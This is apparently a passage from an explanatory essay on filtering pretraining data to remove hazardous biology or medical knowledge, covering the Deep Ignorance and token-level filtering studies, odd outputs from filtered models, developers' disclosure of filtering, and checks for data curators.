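The filters in *Deep Ignorance* targeted knowledge that could indirectly help someone make a biological weapon. To build a blocklist, the researchers had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on such subjects. Their stricter filter removed documents that contained at least two of the terms, or 8.42% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in the final stage. In the final stage, the looser filter used a classifier to check the flagged documents and kept the nearly half that it classified as acceptable, removing only 4.96% of documents.

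To keep the amount of scientific text about the same, the researchers replaced the documents removed by the looser filter with pages that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved. This topic-matched replacement could prevent biology's share of the corpus from falling while changing which parts of biology the model was trained on.

The filtered models, which had 6.9 billion parameters, did no better than chance on questions about the targeted knowledge when they had to judge each answer separately. The researchers saw only minor effects on general tests, which included high-school and college biology. However, they left virology and medical genetics out of those tests because both overlap heavily with the targeted knowledge. A medical student would be most likely to notice a gap in these two subjects. The researchers also warn that removing this much data could affect a model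 in ways that standard tests don't measure.

The researchers also tried filling the gap with false information. They had a language model rewrite the documents on the targeted subjects to make them inaccurate, then added the results to the final stage of training. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and fine-tuning the filtered models on the false documents often raised their scores on the targeted questions. The researchers suspect that the text, though wrong, made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better. Replacement text on a removed subject can thus restore some of the ability the filter was meant to remove.

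Some of the lost knowledge can be supplied later. The filtered models could still answer biology questions when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. The researchers suggest that a company running its own model could let trusted users connect it to a database of sensitive material with legitimate uses.

### Removing words instead of pages

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tests how much related knowledge a more precise filter can preserve. The researchers tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web text.

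Medical text was spread thinly through the corpus. Only about 23% of documents had no medical tokens, while 37% were more than a tenth medical. A document-level classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Removing the flagged documents would therefore discard about as much other text as medical text, and leave many medical passages in the rest.

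For the same reduction in medical ability, filtering individual tokens reduced ability in biology less than filtering whole documents did. It also removed medical ability much more thoroughly. The largest model trained with medical tokens removed predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. On multiple-choice tests, token filtering slightly lowered biology scores but had no noticeable effect on other sciences or non-scientific subjects.

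Filtering also became about ten times less effective if the researchers waited until 40% of the way through training to start it. The AI documents, by contrast, changed base models most when they came last. A developer can apparently add a tendency late in training, but removing knowledge late works much less well because the model has already learned it.

Removing medical tokens from the training data made it easier to train models to refuse medical questions. After refusal training, the token-filtered models refused them about twice as often as unfiltered models did, and rarely refused ordinary requests. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The researchers suggest that token-filtered models learn to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is simpler than recognising toxic uses of familiar words. But these models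 were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily train them to refuse questions about one and answer questions about the other.

### What fills the gap?

The paper on token filtering also includes several models' answers to five randomly chosen medical questions. The answers suggest that when a filter removes one meaning or use of a word, a model may rely on the meanings that remain.

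One test question was how to tell a cold from Covid. The unfiltered model discussed sore throats and coughs. The model trained with medical tokens removed wrote that a cold "is characterized by a lack of heat", usually below 10 °C. Two other filtered models also gave temperatures. With most text about colds as illnesses removed, nearly all the remaining uses of the word would be about cold weather and cold objects.

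Another question was whether doctors can correct diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. The unfiltered model described laser surgery and injections. The model trained with medical tokens removed wrote about therapy as a way to overcome symptoms and "develop a healthier lifestyle". The researchers had deliberately left psychology, mental illness and wellness out of their definition of medicine, so the filter would have kept text on those subjects. Removing clinical medicine would have increased that text's share of all text about health, and the model's answer resembles it.

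The earlier experiments did not show that a theme amplified by accident during filtering also appears more often in a model's output. This evidence comes close to showing that, but it consists of a few printed answers, and nobody counted the themes. The models were small, and some of the wording may have come from the conversations used to train them as chatbots. However, the unfiltered model trained on the same conversations and gave conventional medical answers. The researchers could test the explanation by asking each model several hundred health questions and counting how often it answers with advice about wellness or mental health.

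The answers also show that a model may not indicate when it lacks knowledge. When asked how adults get botulism, a type of food poisoning, one of the filtered models gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Removing medical knowledge to prevent misuse might therefore produce a model that gives ordinary users confident but wrong advice, unless post-training teaches it to refuse.

### What developers disclose

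According to *Deep Ignorance*, several leading developers had said by 2025 that they filtered harmful content from pretraining data. None had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the results.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The company reports removing sexual and other "not safe for work" content and sensitive personal information, and plans to add filters for individual harms in future models. The report's section on safety filtering does not give removal rates or describe any side effects. The company reports that the finished model complied with 81.5% of harmless requests and refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful ones, but these figures reflect both pretraining and post-training.

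The same report contains far more detail about quality filtering. Reflection AI sorted its web pages by subject, removed duplicates, and published the number of tokens in each category before and after filtering. The retention rates and amplification factors below follow from those figures.

| Category | Before quality filtering | After | Retention rate | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
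| Mathematics | 0.55 trillion | 0.30 trillion | 55% | 3.0 |
| Other science and technology | 3.99 trillion | 2.29 trillion | 57% | 3.1 |
| Code | 1.17 trillion | 0.46 trillion | 39% | 2.1 |
| Other English text | 46.96 trillion | 6.69 trillion | 14% | 0.8 |

These are shares of the English web text before the company set its final mixture. The shift was largely deliberate. The company found that a standard set of cleaning rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the technical web text it eventually kept, so it designed separate rules for each subject. It also tested its quality classifier on well-written pages about taboo subjects, which such classifiers can wrongly reject. A company could test a safety filter in the same way.

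A table of how much text a safety filter removed from virology, food safety and veterinary medicine would let outsiders calculate amplification factors without seeing the documents. Publishing the documents themselves would be dangerous, because a collection of texts about weapons would be useful to people who want to cause harm. The biology filters' developers withheld their filtered data as a precaution.

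### Checks before removing a category

A curator should first decide whether the aim is to remove knowledge or change a tendency. To change a tendency, it makes sense to try adding examples of the desired behaviour before removing anything. Adding text about well-behaved AI worked better than filtering. It also worked when researchers added the text late in training, so a developer could test it on an existing base model. But the models trained on those documents averaged two to four percentage points lower on seven general tests.

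If removal still seems worthwhile, the next step is to label a sample of pages by how they treat the subject, as well as by whether they are harmful. For AI discourse, the labels could be hostile, neutral, technical and favourable. The curator can then calculate the share of pages the filter keeps under each label, because a filter that removes almost everything can still raise the hostile share of what remains. The sample should come from the actual corpus, because a filter that works on generated examples may fail on web pages.

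The replacement text also needs checking, because approved pages on the same subject may still contain some of the knowledge the curator wants to remove.

Developers should test the finished model on the subjects closest to the target, even if some loss there is unavoidable. A developer who filters out text about biological weapons, for example, should report virology scores separately instead of leaving them out. The tests should also include open-ended questions about the missing subject, since a multiple-choice score would not show that a model now misinterprets "a cold" as a temperature. Developers should repeat these tests after the full post-training used for the released model, because much of the benefit of filtering AI discourse disappeared at that stage.
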